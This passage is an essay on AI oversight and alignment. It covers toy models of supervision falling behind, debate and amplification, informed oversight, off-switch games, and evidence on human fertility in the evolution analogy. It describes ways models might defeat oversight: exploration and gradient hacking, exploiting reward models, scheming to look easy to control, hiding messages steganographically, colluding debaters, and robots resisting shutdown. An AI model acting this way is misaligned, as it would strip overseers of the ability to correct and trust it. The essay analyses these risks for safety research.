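A little algebra shows how supervision can continue unchanged and stop being sufficient. The following model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities. Suppose that the inner process departs from the outer objective by an amount *g* in each step, where a step is a fixed unit of time, such as a minute. Every *T* steps, the outer process makes a correction that removes a share *k* of the departure that has built up. The departure peaks just before each correction. Once the peak has settled at some value *P*, a correction leaves (1 − *k*)*P*, the next *T* steps add *gT*, and the total must come to *P* again:

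*P* = (1 − *k*)*P* + *gT*, which gives *P* = *gT*/*k*

Suppose *T* is 100, *k* is 0.5 and the tolerance is 10. If *g* is 0.01, the successive peaks are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, settling at 2. If the inner process speeds up tenfold, so that *g* is 0.1, and the supervision stays the same, the peaks become 10, 15 and 17.5 and settle at 20, twice the tolerance, even though the overseer makes every correction properly. The first peak doesn't exceed the tolerance, so a developer who tested the faster system for a single interval would conclude that control was working.

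| Case | *g* | *T* | *k* | Peak settles at | Within a tolerance of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 100 | 0.5 | 2 | Yes |
| Inner process ten times faster | 0.1 | 100 | 0.5 | 20 | No |
| Inner process and corrections both ten times faster | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | Yes |
| Slow inner process, corrections a tenth as effective | 0.01 | 100 | 0.05 | 20 | No |

*SAHOO* (2026), a framework for AI systems that improve themselves in repeated cycles, includes a similar requirement called "drift boundedness", under which a Goal Drift Index must stay below a learned threshold in every cycle. *SAHOO* treats a breach as a sign that the system has fundamentally changed its behaviour, possibly because it has become misaligned. The requirement is sensible, but it protects developers only if the index measures the departures they care about, and the cleaning robot's behaviour wouldn't drift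 until the day it found out about the dirt.

The toy model favours the overseer by assuming that each correction removes a share of the departure. Corrections therefore remove more when more has accumulated, and the peak always levels off. If a correction could remove at most 5 units, the overseer could still remove all of the 1 unit that the slow process adds between corrections. But the fast process adds 10 units, so its peaks would be 10, 15, 20, 25 and so on, rising without limit.

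Departures may also be abrupt. Mowshowitz remarks in the comments under his post that people depart abruptly as soon as they know they have an opportunity. A cashier might be honest for years until she discovers that nobody counts one of the tills. If a single departure exceeds the tolerance, even an immediate correction comes too late, and the developer has to rely on limits set beforehand.

### Whether developers can simply correct more often

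Pope's side can reply that developers control *T*. Natural selection could make corrections only once a generation, but Pope told a critic that AI developers can choose any ratio of supervision to running time and intervene whenever they want. In the model, cutting *T* from 100 to 50 lowers the fast process's peak from 20 to 10, which is just within the tolerance.

This is an advantage over evolution, but it takes effort. If an overseer with a fixed amount of attention checks twice as often by making each check half as thorough, *T* falls from 100 to 50 and *k* falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the peak is still 20. More frequent correction helps only if it adds to the total effort, or if someone finds a way to correct well with less effort.

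The commenter who defended Pope against Mowshowitz also argued that rapid progress in AI isn't enough for a sharp left turn, because the inner process has to speed up without the outer one speeding up too. If AI progress also makes training and supervision faster, the ratio between the two processes need not change, as in the third row of the table. He asked why the inner process should get nearly all of the benefit.

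Mowshowitz's scenario suggests an answer, though he doesn't give one directly. He imagines AI systems that do research as well as a human expert, at machine speed and in many copies. He expects them to speed up the work for some years, followed by a period of months in which people are mostly uninvolved. If people are still making the corrections at that point, *T* can't shrink much, because people need time to read and think. OpenAI's Superalignment project, which Jan Leike helped to lead, aimed to get round this limit by having AI systems do alignment research too. That could shorten *T* a great deal, but *k* would then depend on whether the AI systems doing the correcting were themselves sound.

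### When the inner process weakens the correction

Besides outrunning its corrections, the inner process might make them less effective. With *g* at its original slow value, reducing *k* from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the peak from 2 to 10. Reducing *k* to 0.05 raises it to 20, the same peak that a tenfold increase in speed produces. If *k* falls to zero, the departure grows by 1 in every interval for as long as the process runs.

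The commenter who compared training to curve fitting had proposed nearly the same two routes as a replacement for Pope's third condition. He said the inner optimiser need not run without supervision. It could run so much faster than the outer optimiser that updates arrive too late, or it could make the updates ineffective through exploration hacking or gradient hacking. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain behaviour during training, so there is nothing to reward or penalise. In gradient hacking, a model behaves so that the updates leave its objective intact. Both require the model to know a good deal about how its trainers will adjust it, and the thread contains no example of either.

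He also thought that models learn much faster from their context (what they read and work out while running) than from gradient descent. Pope disputed this, estimating that the two speeds were within about a factor of ten of each other. He argued that learning from context works best in situations similar to the training data, because the model still draws on what it learned in training. If so, *g* would stay low within any one run. Pope's estimate fits 2023 models answering short prompts better than it fits later models trained to reason for thousands of steps.

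Corrections can also weaken without any scheming by the model, and Pope himself describes how. In the comments under Mowshowitz's post, he outlines a loop in which a system improves on its training data. A model generates many outputs, a classifier picks the best ones, and developers train the next model on those. The classifier could be another model, a person, or a program that runs the output and scores it. The loop can repeat for as long as the classifier's scores track real quality, but Pope adds that in most fields they eventually stop doing so, and the gains end.

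Mowshowitz accepted most of this but was more pessimistic. He thought each new model would inherit the classifier's flaws and any exploits it had missed, and he expected later rounds to amplify them. To repeat the loop safely, developers would need a classifier that stays reliable against the model at every step, which he expected only in rare fields like chess.

Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's outputs contain a flaw that makes the classifier twice as likely to pick them as the others. If each new model reproduces the mix it was trained on, the odds of a flawed output double every round. They rise from 1 to 99 to 128 to 99 after seven rounds, when more than half of the outputs are flawed. No model in the sequence tried to deceive anyone, and the classifier kept working throughout, but its approval became weaker evidence that an output was sound. A developer can interrupt this by checking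 samples in some independent way, if one exists.

### What the three conditions were for

Pope's main complaint in his reply was that Mowshowitz had misread him. Pope said the three conditions were only for a repeat of the human leap by the same mechanism, so Mowshowitz's argument that misalignment could happen under much broader conditions didn't contradict Pope's claim.

Pope made the same complaint about his sections on AI systems that do AI research or refine their own training data. Mowshowitz had taken them to argue that alignment is easy. Pope said he had meant only that neither practice would cause misalignment by itself. A reader could accept this and still believe that faster research leads to more capable systems, and that something else about those systems makes them misaligned.

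Mowshowitz apologised for reading one of the claims too broadly and agreed that Pope had never presented the conditions as necessary for misalignment in general. But he didn't accept that they were necessary for the comparison with evolution. He questioned why the comparison should depend on a gap of nine orders of magnitude, or on anyone having acted deliberately. Evolution does nothing deliberately, so requiring deliberate action makes the AI case less like the human one. He wrote, "I notice I am confused," and thought that neither of them could fully understand why the other took such an extreme position.

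Pope's answer is a fair defence of his claim about evolution, but it doesn't refute the insufficient-control argument. A developer who has checked that none of the three conditions applies still has to work out whether the corrections are frequent and effective enough.

Mowshowitz and Pope disagreed more in their expectations than in their arguments. Mowshowitz wrote that large enough advances in capability "inherently break our desired alignment properties under all known techniques." Pope has said that even very simple techniques, such as training on human feedback, will most likely work on superhuman models, and that all the reasons people have given for expecting otherwise seem extremely weak to him. In the toy model, Mowshowitz's view is that *g* rises or *k* falls as systems improve, while Pope's is that neither changes enough to matter.

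### Whether success with current systems counts

Pope argued that if odd training data often interfered with alignment techniques, those techniques wouldn't work on current models, which train on hugely varied internet text. Mowshowitz allowed that this was some evidence, because the techniques could have failed on those models. But he objected that Pope had ignored the reason people expect trouble, which is that the techniques will break as capabilities advance. He thought that using experiments on today's systems to learn about much more general ones assumes the point in dispute.

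He overstates this. Experiments on a series of increasingly capable models can show whether corrections are becoming more or less effective, and that trend is some evidence even if it might not continue. A commenter on his post claimed that the trend was good, because nearly all the evidence the commenter had seen suggested that more capable systems are easier to work with and that techniques developed on weaker models usually work better on stronger ones.

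Another participant raised two problems with this claim. It would stop being true if a system were scheming against its developers, since such a system could make itself look easy to work with if it wanted to. He also thought it would be easy to construct a failure that involved no scheming. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate each output. If the training goes on too long, the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and its scores keep rising while its outputs get worse. He expected a more capable model to reach this point sooner, so training for a fixed number of steps could produce good results on one model and bad results on a more capable one. A developer who chose a new stopping point for each model would probably still see improvement on most tasks.

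## The case that a weaker overseer can control a stronger system

A reward model breaks down under long training because it only estimates what people want. Some judgements don't rely on such an estimate. For example, anyone with a calculator can check whether a product is right, even if it came from a system that is better at mathematics than any living person. People who think a weaker overseer can control a stronger system want more supervision to work like this. They would use tasks whose results are easy to check, give the overseer AI help that improves along with the system, or reward a second strong system for exposing the first one's mistakes.

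### Judging can be easier than producing

Factorising 8,633 by trial means dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and the following primes until the twenty-fourth, 89, goes in exactly. Checking that 8,633 is 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. Adding two digits to the number makes the range of possible divisors about ten times as long, but the multiplication only slightly harder. Nobody has publicly factorised the 617-digit numbers that protect much of the traffic on the internet, yet a laptop could check a proposed answer in a fraction of a second.

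A small program can also check a formal proof without any insight, however ingenious the proof is, because every step must apply a listed rule and the program can check the steps one by one. But it can't tell whether the formal statement is the theorem people care about. A system that searches hard for proofs may find an easy one that exploits a mistake in the statement, so a person still has to read the statement carefully.

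*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) relates this to complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check in polynomial time. Training a system to copy human demonstrations resembles P, because the system learns only what people can already do. Training it on human judgements resembles NP, because people can recognise a good backflip without being able to do one.

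Pope's condition for learning without new data depends on the same gap, since the system must judge its outputs better than it produces them. He later clarified that the gap is a property of the system, while the field determines how long the gap is likely to last. In board games it lasts indefinitely, because the rules determine who won. A strategy can still look good because it beat a weak opponent, so developers test each new version against many opponents, mostly earlier versions.

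Pope concedes that most important fields have no such reliable check. Mowshowitz adds that it matters whether the judge can usefully tell good from bad at all, not whether judging is the easier task.

Mowshowitz is right that an advantage in judging may not be enough. Suppose one attempt in a million at some hard problem is correct, and the checker accepts every correct attempt and one wrong attempt in a thousand. In a million attempts, it would accept about one correct answer and a thousand wrong ones. The harder the problem, the lower the checker's error rate has to be. Checking an answer by multiplication is reliable enough however hard the problem is, but an expert's opinion of a business plan isn't.

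### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, pointed out that when an overseer can't rely on an easy check, being more capable than the system it judges may not be enough. In his informed-oversight problem, an agent A takes an action, an overseer B scores it, and training pushes A towards whatever earns high scores. B may be more capable than A in general and still not know something that A knows.

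Suppose A has to paint an original picture but copies an obscure one instead. B may be a far better judge of art, but it might have to search every picture ever made to detect the copying, while A only has to remember which one it used. Giving B the same data as A doesn't solve the problem. An agent defending a computer network may have learned to spot signs of an attack that its overseer sees in the same logs but doesn't understand.

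Oversight is harder when there is a short proof of bad behaviour but none of good behaviour. *Informed oversight*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this by contrasting sudoku with steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking data. An agent that has solved a sudoku can show the completed grid and has every reason to do so. An agent that draws a picture has no short proof that the picture contains no hidden message. If there is a hidden message, a short proof of it exists, but the agent that hid it won't volunteer that proof.

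B could look at A's reasoning as well as its action, but as Arbital notes, B would then have to understand how A thinks. Christiano also considered rewarding A for explaining itself, by scoring how informative the explanation is and adding that to the score B gives the action. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this can fail when a good explanation would lower B's score for the action. If A paints a picture by copying and says so, it gains points for the explanation but loses points for the picture, so whether it discloses the copying depends on how the designer weighted the two scores.

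Another proposal is meant to work even if B usually misses bad behaviour. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* borrows a principle from Jeremy Bentham, who thought that punishments should grow as the chance of catching the offender falls. If a forbidden action gains the agent 1 point and B detects it once in 1,000 times, any penalty above 1,000 points means the agent loses points on average by taking the action. This requires B to make almost no false accusations. If B wrongly accuses the agent once in every 10,000 innocent actions, the agent loses about 0.1 points per innocent action on average. The scheme also requires the agent to learn from a penalty that it almost never receives, or to work out the odds for itself.

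### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose building a more knowledgeable overseer out of the system itself. A person works with several copies of the current model, and the model learns to match what this team can do. The method is called iterated amplification, and it runs four processes at once:

1. The person receives a question and breaks it into subquestions. Copies of the model answer these, and the person combines the results into a full answer.
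2. A second model learns to imitate the person's choices of subquestions and ways of combining answers, so that the person doesn't have to take part in every example.
3. This imitator and copies of the main model answer a large number of questions together.
4. The main model trains on these questions and answers until it can give similar answers directly.

The improved model then provides better assistants, which improve the team again. The team should stay slightly more capable than the model throughout, although the person alone may become far less capable than the model.

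One of their test problems amounts to repeating a fixed shuffle of 64 cards and asking where a given card ends up. The overseer can look up what one shuffle does, so it can work out two shuffles by looking twice, and the model learns to answer questions about two shuffles directly. The overseer can then work out four shuffles by asking the model where the card goes after two, and where a card in that position goes after two more. Repeating this process gives eight, sixteen and thirty-two. The model learns to produce the correct answer for thirty-two shuffles even though nobody gives it that answer.

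Christiano and colleagues tried five such puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The program had to demonstrate 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions per puzzle, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. This is good evidence that the loop can be stable when correct decompositions exist, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it is no evidence that people can find them for messy real problems.

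Errors could also build up. If each answer needs two correct answers from the level below and nothing catches mistakes, 99 per cent reliability at the bottom becomes about 53 per cent after six levels. Accuracy fell much less in the experiments, with only a slight loss between levels. In those puzzles, the program could often detect inconsistent answers and report that it had no result, but a person combining opinions about economic policy would have fewer ways to detect them.

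The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy alone. Even a team that is only 10 per cent better gives the model something to learn from. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, the person could ask different copies to estimate the costs, forecast the demand and look for risks. Christiano and colleagues take encouragement from human organisations, which often outperform individuals. But some abilities may not divide up this way. A chess grandmaster sees at a glance that a position is lost, while a committee of weaker players who each examine one piece might never see it.

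Amplification tries to solve the informed-oversight problem by giving the overseer access to whatever information the model has, but it may not succeed. The model doesn't have to reach its answers the way the team did. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving it in pieces. But a model that has found its own shortcuts may have information that no subquestion brings out, like the painter who remembers which picture it copied.

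For this reason, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the team also inspects the model whenever it changes. This is harder than answering questions, because the team has to recognise a dangerous model before the model does anything dangerous. The team doesn't need to be certain, though. If it can't tell whether a model is acceptable, developers can train the model to be more transparent and the team can look again. Inspection also costs money. If the team costs ten times as much to run as the model, checking one action in ten doubles the total bill.

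### Debate

Developers could make the judge's task easier by setting two strong systems against each other, instead of strengthening the judge. Irving and colleagues propose a zero-sum game in which two AI debaters answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which debater said the most useful true things.

They illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska, and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have chosen wrongly by deciding earlier, but the debate continues until neither side can change the judge's mind by saying more. The judge hears only the line of argument that two strong opponents thought decisive, rather than every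 consideration about both places.

The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a debater who wants to win should tell the truth. The main theoretical support is a theorem that, when both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes problems that would take the judge longer than the age of the universe to solve on its own, such as finding perfect play in many board games.

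Counting primes shows how the theorem works. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge asks her to split the total between the two halves of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to 26, so at least one is false, and her opponent Bob points to a false one. She then has to split the count for that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Primes in the range | Alice's claim |
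|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 25 | 26 |
| 51–100 | 10 | 11 |
| 76–100 | 4 | 5 |
| 89–100 | 2 | 3 |
| 95–100 | 1 | 2 |
| 98–100 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 |

At the end, Alice has to defend the claim that 100 is prime. The judge has done six small additions and one check. A range up to a billion would take about 30 rounds, because each round halves the range. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

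The judge's own effort can be smaller still. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures that effort by how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose a computation consists of a million simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. Naming one gate in a million takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits and Alice's values for the gate's output and two inputs, for a total of 23 bits.

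Whenever a debate with a polynomial-time judge can settle a problem, some debate can settle it with a number of queries that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The paper that proves this concludes that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, whatever the problem. That is a little too optimistic, because 20 is the minimum for a problem that depends on every bit, and the number rises with the work needed to check the original debate. If that check needed a million cubed gates, the paper's formula would give about 63 queries of one bit each, which a person could still read in under a minute.

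These theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Human judges do, and Irving and colleagues worry that people will reject sound arguments that contradict their beliefs. People may also have to rule on arguments whose concepts they don't understand. A judge who has never studied category theory could still confirm that a conclusion follows from premises both debaters accept, but much expert reasoning isn't explicit enough to check this way. The first results with people are mixed at best. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found no overall advantage from two simple kinds of help for judges, one of which showed them arguments for both answers.

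### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power hid a serious problem. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate. The honest debater may be confident that the conclusion is false and still lose, because the rules require it to identify the wrong step.

Suppose Alice claims a 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so Bob knows that at least one of her 1,000 claims is false. But he would have to factorise the number to know which one. If he guesses, he will probably pick a true claim and lose. Questioning Alice doesn't help, because she doesn't know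 where the divisor is either. The judge could run the quick test here and ignore the ranges, but there may be no such test in a debate about biology or economics.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras gave a partial answer in *Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (2023). In their protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially more. The debaters argue about the steps of a fixed procedure, so the dishonest debater can't invent its own way of dividing up the problem. The honest debater can run the procedure itself and point to the first step where its opponent's account differs from its own.

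This removes the obfuscation by assuming that a suitable procedure exists. The question must have a solution that people could in principle verify step by step and that is short enough for the honest debater to carry out in full. The protocols also cover procedures that involve chance or human judgement, as long as small changes in the probabilities at each step don't change the result much. A question that a strong system answers by trained intuition may have no such procedure.

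In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, which relaxes the first requirement. The prover, Alice, can break her claim into parts however she likes. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each part is true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice can then challenge his probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on one of the disputed parts.

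In the example, Bob can assign a probability of 0.999 to Alice's claim about each of the 1,000 ranges. If the judge treats the claims as independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 per cent, which is too low to support her conclusion. Alice has no better idea than Bob where the divisor is. This used to protect her, but now it prevents her from showing that any particular estimate is wrong.

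But the same strategy can defeat an honest prover. If the number is prime, Bob can still assign 0.999 to each range, and Alice can win only by showing that the right figure is 1. The difference may be too small for the judge to detect. She therefore needs an argument whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the estimates. The 2025 result assumes that she has one, a condition known as stability. Such arguments probably exist where many separate pieces of evidence support a conclusion. They are harder to find where the conclusion depends on a long proof that fails if any single step is wrong. Under the stability assumption, the honest debater needs only about as much computing power as its opponent.

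### When a system should defer to a weaker overseer

Amplification and debate are both meant to improve the overseer's judgement. Other theorists take the overseer's limits as given and study when a more capable system would still accept correction. Their work starts from the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. In the game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot's objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

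Suppose that the robot thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of costing 20. Acting is worth −2 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 6, because the person allows the action only when it is good. If the person decides wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

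which is better than switching off as long as the person makes mistakes less than about 43 per cent of the time.

Suppose the robot becomes 99 per cent sure that the action is good. Acting is then worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so the robot should wait only if the person makes mistakes less than about 2 per cent of the time. A robot that learns quickly will therefore stop deferring even if the overseer is as reliable as before. The person is better off if the robot's confidence is justified, but a robot that is confidently mistaken about what the person wants will act without waiting for the correction it needs.

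Garber and colleagues showed in 2025 that, even without such a mistake, a robot acting in the person's interests may resist being switched off if it knows things the person doesn't. Also in 2025, Aran Nayebi proposed avoiding the dependence on uncertainty by ranking the robot's objectives strictly, so that no amount of success at a lower-ranked objective can make up for failure at a higher one. If accepting correction ranks above the task, growing confidence about the task gives the robot no reason to resist correction. Developers would still have to train a system that has this ranking.

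In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), at each step an agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, and a person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can correct an action only if the agent asks and the person is overseeing. The paper's central result gives conditions under which, if the agent benefits from choosing to act alone, that choice doesn't make the person worse off.

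The proof assumes that the agent's total value is Φ + *U*, where Φ is shared with the person and *U* doesn't depend on the agent's own behaviour. The person's value is Φ + *W*, where *W* doesn't depend on the person's behaviour but may depend on the agent's. If the agent gains by acting alone instead of asking, Φ must have risen, because *U* can't have changed. As long as *W* doesn't fall when the agent stops asking, the person's value can't have fallen either. Overman and Bayati call this condition on *W* the ask-burden assumption. It holds if answering questions is a chore for the person, but it can fail if the person benefits from being asked, for instance by learning how the agent works.

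The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both players identical rewards. Overman and Bayati also show that if each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, then an agent that gains by acting alone can reduce the person's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 100. The loss is then at most 4 if κ is 0.01, which might be tolerable, but if κ is 0.25 the bound rises to 100 and gives no protection, because the person could lose the entire reward.

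The overseer in this model can be very weak. In one simulation, an agent had learned an efficient route across a grid before the researchers put lava in its way. The overseer could recognise lava but knew nothing about the destination, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. The pair still learned to reach the destination without touching the lava. In a second test, language models played both the agent and the person in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask for oversight at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones.

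These results show that an overseer can be useful without understanding the task, as long as it can recognise danger and the agent consults it. But Overman and Bayati deliberately rule out forced intervention, so safety in their model depends entirely on the agent choosing to ask. They intend the model for cases where people lose control through misplaced trust or overload, not for an agent working against them. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises the reward its designers wrote down, so it doesn't cover an inner optimiser that learned some other objective.

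### Motives and imperfect training

Christiano distinguishes two main ways supervision can fail. The overseer's evaluations may not be good enough, or a model may behave well during training only because this serves some long-term aim of its own, which it pursues once conditions change. Amplification and debate mainly address the first failure. Christiano and colleagues argue that copies of a model have an advantage over human teams because they have no office politics. They reason that training prepares the copies only to solve the problem in front of them. But if the model has an aim of its own, every copy probably shares it, and the overseer is relying on all of them for advice.

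Debate has a similar weakness. The debaters should be about equally strong, since otherwise the stronger one could tell lies that the other couldn't refute. Developers can easily arrange this by using the same network for both. But two copies are also likely to have the same blind spots, and they may both favour the same false answer. Irving and colleagues keep the game strictly competitive partly to prevent collusion. They also consider a debater that breaks into the computer running the debate and makes both sides win for ever. Its opponent could win honestly by exposing the attempt, but it would do so only if its goal were to win the debate.

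When an answer is easy to check, the overseer has much less need to trust the system's motives, because a correct factorisation is correct whatever the system was trying to achieve. But checking the answer doesn't reveal what else the system did while working, or whether a system that reports failure could have succeeded.

Even debaters trained only to win may make too many mistakes. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to find the false half in every round. If he is right 99 per cent of the time, he gets through all 30 rounds of a debate about a billion numbers only about 74 per cent of the time. Alice would still do better by telling the truth, and training should keep pushing her towards honesty. But when she lies, a judge who trusts the result will be wrong in about one debate in four.

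Training might also fail to settle on honest play. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, gradually forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then become vulnerable to whichever debater starts lying again first. Developers can sometimes prevent this by training debaters against older versions of their opponents. The first version of the Go program AlphaGo trained against such a pool, while later versions worked without one. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why this kind of training should reliably converge on the best play.

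## Whether human culture has escaped reproductive fitness

People have been passing on culture under natural selection for far longer than the few years that debate and amplification have been tested. Birth records contain some of the results, so we can check parts of the claim that humans have escaped natural selection.

The claim can mean that people don't aim at fitness, that they leave fewer descendants than they could, or that human populations will shrink as a result. None of these implies the others. A rabbit has no concept of fitness and so can't aim at it, but it breeds as if fitness were its aim. The world's population roughly quadrupled during the twentieth century, even though many parents had fewer children than they could have afforded to raise.

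In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz is mainly concerned with how people behave. He thinks reproductive fitness still shapes culture in fundamental ways, but less successfully now that culture changes faster relative to human lifetimes. As a result, he thinks, far more people now belong to cultures that are very bad at reproducing. Earlier cultures of this kind, such as Christian monasticism, limited their own size.

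### What people want

If people aimed at reproductive fitness, Byrnes writes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, they would bid their life savings to become sperm donors. A donor can pass on his genes to many children whom other people will feed and educate. In practice, sperm banks have to recruit donors and often pay them.

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell points to the old nobility's talk of bloodlines and the biblical command to be fruitful and multiply. He thinks at least some people in the past consciously pursued something like fitness. They may have, but a family that leaves its land to one son and sends another to a monastery seems to care more about its name than its number of descendants.

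Kaj Sotala objects to the framing of the question. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not the thing being selected for. Suppose a moth breeder keeps all of her pale moths and half of her dark ones. The pale moths are then twice as fit, but she is breeding for paleness, and the fitness figures only measure how strictly she selects. The traits favoured in the wild also change. Dark peppered moths spread in England when soot blackened the trees, and pale ones returned when the air got cleaner.

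On this view, humans still have the desires that natural selection produced. They like sweet food and sex, and most want children and look after the ones they have. They have always wanted other things too. Sotala concludes that people who choose a career over a third child are weighing the same desires their ancestors had, under new conditions.

The breeder example leaves out why the favoured colour changed. Birds ate the moths they could see, so whichever colour helped moths survive became more common. We can reasonably call survival and reproduction the standard in both periods, even though that standard isn't written down anywhere in nature. Sotala also accepts a weaker version of the usual argument, in which a drive keeps working as before while its consequences change. He rejects only the stronger conclusion that we should expect an AI system's behaviour to depart from its intended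 goal almost beyond recognition.

Byrnes illustrates the weaker version with a fictional designer called Ev. She built humans 100,000 years ago to have high fitness in the Africa of that time, and tested them there. When she returns in 2025, their drives are unchanged, but people now take one drug to suppress the hunger she gave them and another to prevent pregnancy, and they satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Ev never got people to want fitness for its own sake. This made little difference in her test environment and became important only when people could remake their surroundings.

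### Whether small families pay off later

Having fewer children could still increase fitness if those children had enough children of their own. A woman with five children who each raise one child has five grandchildren, while a woman with two children who each raise three has six. Something like this may happen in poor societies. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) reported evidence of a trade-off between the number of children and their later reproduction, using church records of three generations of Finns from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

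*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested whether small families in a rich society did better in money, schooling and number of descendants. The study followed 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and linked them to their parents and to all their registered descendants born by the end of 2009.

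People whose parents had one or two children got school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those whose parents had seven or more. They were also much more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. These benefits were largest for families who were already well off, and most of them persisted, though smaller, among the original parents' great-grandchildren.

To measure long-term fitness, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, given the descendant's age, sex and existing children. They multiplied each estimate by the share of genes the descendant had inherited from the person in the study, and added up the results. A young granddaughter expected to have 1.8 more children would contribute 1.8 × 0.25 = 0.45, and a son or daughter past reproductive age would contribute nothing.

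Fitness by this measure rose in nearly a straight line with the number of children a person had, for people from richer and poorer backgrounds alike. If having a small family increased fitness in the long run, fitness should have peaked at some moderate number of children. The correlation between number of children and estimated fitness was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The people in the study had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than the number that would have maximised their fitness. People who grew up in families of seven or more had slightly higher estimated fitness than those from families of one or two.

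Part of the correlation is automatic, because anyone without children scores zero. But that can't explain why fitness kept rising from moderate to large families. The measure also leaves out help to other relatives, so a childless aunt who paid for her nieces' education would score zero. This omission probably matters little, because such advantages didn't lead to more children in later generations.

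The study covers one generation from one part of Sweden and contains no genetic data, so it can't show which genes are becoming more common. Bolund (2017) contrasts it with conflicting results from other populations. Still, the study is unusually good evidence on a question that many researchers had treated as settled. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, behavioural ecologists tended to assume from low birth rates and widespread childlessness that people in industrial societies don't maximise fitness, which may be partly why they studied those societies less. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, found no evidence that families who have fewer children make up for it in later generations.

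### Counting people or counting shares

Cannell accepts that individuals fall short of maximising their reproductive fitness, but thinks this doesn't matter. He takes evolution's objective to be something like the number of copies of human genes, and by that measure he puts humans more than 10,000 times ahead of a typical species of great ape. He compares criticising evolution because people use condoms to criticising one detail of a design that has achieved a near-record score. If AI turned out as well for its makers as humans have for evolution, he says, that would be the best outcome they could hope for.

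The main reply under his post is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the total number of copies falls. Suppose that carriers of a certain gene have 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but that everyone has fewer offspring as carriers become more common, with the reduction reaching half when everyone is a carrier. The gene still spreads, because carriers always have more offspring than the non-carriers around them. Once everyone has it, each individual leaves 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 times as many offspring as at the start, and the population may die out.

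Cannell answered that if a gene could score perfectly on a measure by nearly wiping out its species, that measure can't capture what evolution is about. He added that selection also acts between groups and species, which limits such genes. His critic agreed, but thought that nearly all of selection's power comes from competition within a gene pool. The critic has the better case on how selection works. Cannell's broader point still stands, because nobody in the exchange showed that humans have failed by either measure so far. But a high score today doesn't show that control will last, and much of the human population growth he counts came from farming and medicine, which are products of culture.

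In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), Katja Grace proposes an even broader sense of selection, which favours whatever continues to exist, including ideas, tools and rocks. Selection gave humans only urges suited to life 200,000 years ago. Yet by this standard they could be doing very well, because they might spread through the galaxy and last for an extremely long time.

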